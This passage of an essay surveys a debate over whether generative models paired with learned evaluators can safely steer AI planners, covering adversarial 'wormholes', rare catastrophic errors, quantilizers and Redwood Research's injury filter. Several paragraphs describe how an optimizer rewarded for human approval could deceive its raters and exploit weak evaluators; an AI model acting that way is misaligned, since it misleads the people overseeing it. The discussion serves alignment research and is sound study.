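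He finds a study by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo more striking. They trained classifiers to resist changes of size 1, 3 or 10, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, and then searched for changes of up to 30 that altered the classifiers' labels. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. People who saw the altered images for up to 0.8 seconds also changed their answers, while random changes of size 30 had no effect. They call these short routes between apparently distant categories "wormholes". The results suggest that the classifiers and the people were using similar features.

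*Ironing Out the Squiggles* uses these results to revisit a 2018 exchange. Yudkowsky expected functions learned by gradient descent to keep "weird squiggles", special inputs on which the learned answer is wrong, even with any feasible amount of computing power. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought that classifying every altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly, and that adversarial training would probably succeed with enough of both. Davis, who describes himself as inexpert, sees the wormhole study as a clue that Christiano may be right, but says it may be too early to tell.

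The study covers changes of limited size to labelled photographs. A reader of the essay objected that an evaluator of plans has no such limit to train against. Adversarial training needs a rule for which changes an adversary may make, and it usually assumes that changes within the allowed size don't alter the label. A planner that searches over possible futures is not bound by such a rule, and a tiny change to a plan can reverse its consequences. Asking people to label arbitrary plans would be slow, and a search could exploit their errors. Later measurements by Salvatore and colleagues also suggest that robust classifiers still accept far too many inputs.

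### Realistic outputs that are wrong

Supporters conceded that the learned distribution can include bad outputs. One of them wrote that a dangerous planner is best pictured as a powerful generator paired with an evaluator too weak to tell good plans from bad. Asked for a happy human, it would return an "ultra realistic image of a skeleton". The generative model can therefore guarantee that a plan is coherent but not that it is good, and a coherent plan for something harmful is more dangerous than an incoherent one.

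The critics thought the biggest difference between faces and plans was how easily people can judge them. People can spot a skeleton at a glance, and a picture that looks like a face to everyone is a picture of a face. But judging a plan requires predicting its consequences, so a plan can look excellent to everyone who examines it and still have terrible results. One critic argued that the problem would remain even if developers replaced the evaluator with many perfectly diligent human labellers. An optimizer rewarded for futures that people approve of can create a false appearance of success, and it will tend to do so whenever deceiving people is easier than doing the task.

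Erdil gave a reason to expect training to produce this. To predict which plans people will approve, a network can either model the world to work out which plans succeed or model the people who rate them. For a hard problem, modelling the people may be simpler. The diffusion model that wrote the requested number above its turtles is a small example of this.

The supporters' replies were more speculative here. They suggested testing in simulation and replacing detailed human values with a target such as human empowerment, which means preserving people's ability to do whatever they choose. One supporter noted that training a model to imitate people playing the video game Minecraft had not produced deceptive strategies. This is weak evidence about systems that optimize for approval, because deceiving a judge gains nothing in the game.

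Rare mistakes were a separate worry. Erdil guessed that a million generated faces would include one or two that look very unrealistic. A bad face harms nobody, and developers can correct the model afterwards. They can't learn from a catastrophic mistake in the same way, and good average performance doesn't limit the damage a single mistake could do. With an error rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one error is about 10% over 100,000 decisions and 63% over a million.

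Testing for such errors takes many samples. If 31% of the website's faces were defective, eight good faces in a row would still occur about 5% of the time. Ruling out a defect rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million good faces in a row. Erdil also mentioned a filter that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, built to stop a language model from writing stories in which anyone gets hurt. By his account, it worked in almost all cases but fell well short of the very high reliability the researchers wanted.

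The person Erdil was arguing with replied that a system with one bad action in a million would be a great relief compared with one that always aims at a terrible outcome. Erdil agreed that a future without any value was not the most likely result. He expected systems that mostly do as intended and occasionally make very damaging mistakes.

Ordinary human behaviour also includes some dangerous actions. Erdil's example was aimed at methods that combine an imitation of human actions with a score, as quantilizers do. A person might well try to build a powerful optimizer, so a model of human actions gives that a fairly high probability. Suppose one person in 10,000 would respond to a hard task by launching an unrestrained optimizer, and this choice scores very well. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% would then make that choice on average once in every 100 such tasks. The new optimizer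 has no connection to the base distribution, so the first system's restraint does not limit it.

Grace sets a lower standard for acceptable outcomes than her critics do. She argues that human values differ from person to person and so occupy a region, and that a future run by an AI with values in that region need not be worse than one run by other people. Incentives can also keep somewhat worse values in check, as they do with most ill-intentioned humans, though she expects this to work less well for more capable systems. On this standard, a confined policy can sometimes be wrong as long as it is close enough, and she says nobody knows how close that is.

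### Where the disagreement remains

Supporters and critics agree that an unrestrained search against a learned score produces garbage, that a lightly guided generative model mostly avoids this, and that a realistic output can still be disastrous. Supporters are optimistic because they expect the evaluator to improve as fast as the planner. Critics expect the pursuit of unusual results to weaken the restraint that the generative model provides, and they expect the evaluator to fall behind, especially once people can no longer tell which plans worked.

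Researchers could narrow part of this gap by training the image model without faces, or by counting how many false successes remain after each round of retraining. They would learn less about whether people can judge plans whose effects they don't understand, because they would need a correct answer to check people's judgments against.

A person's opinion of the face analogy doesn't determine how much they worry about AI. Erdil found the analogy unconvincing but described himself as less worried about AI than Grace.
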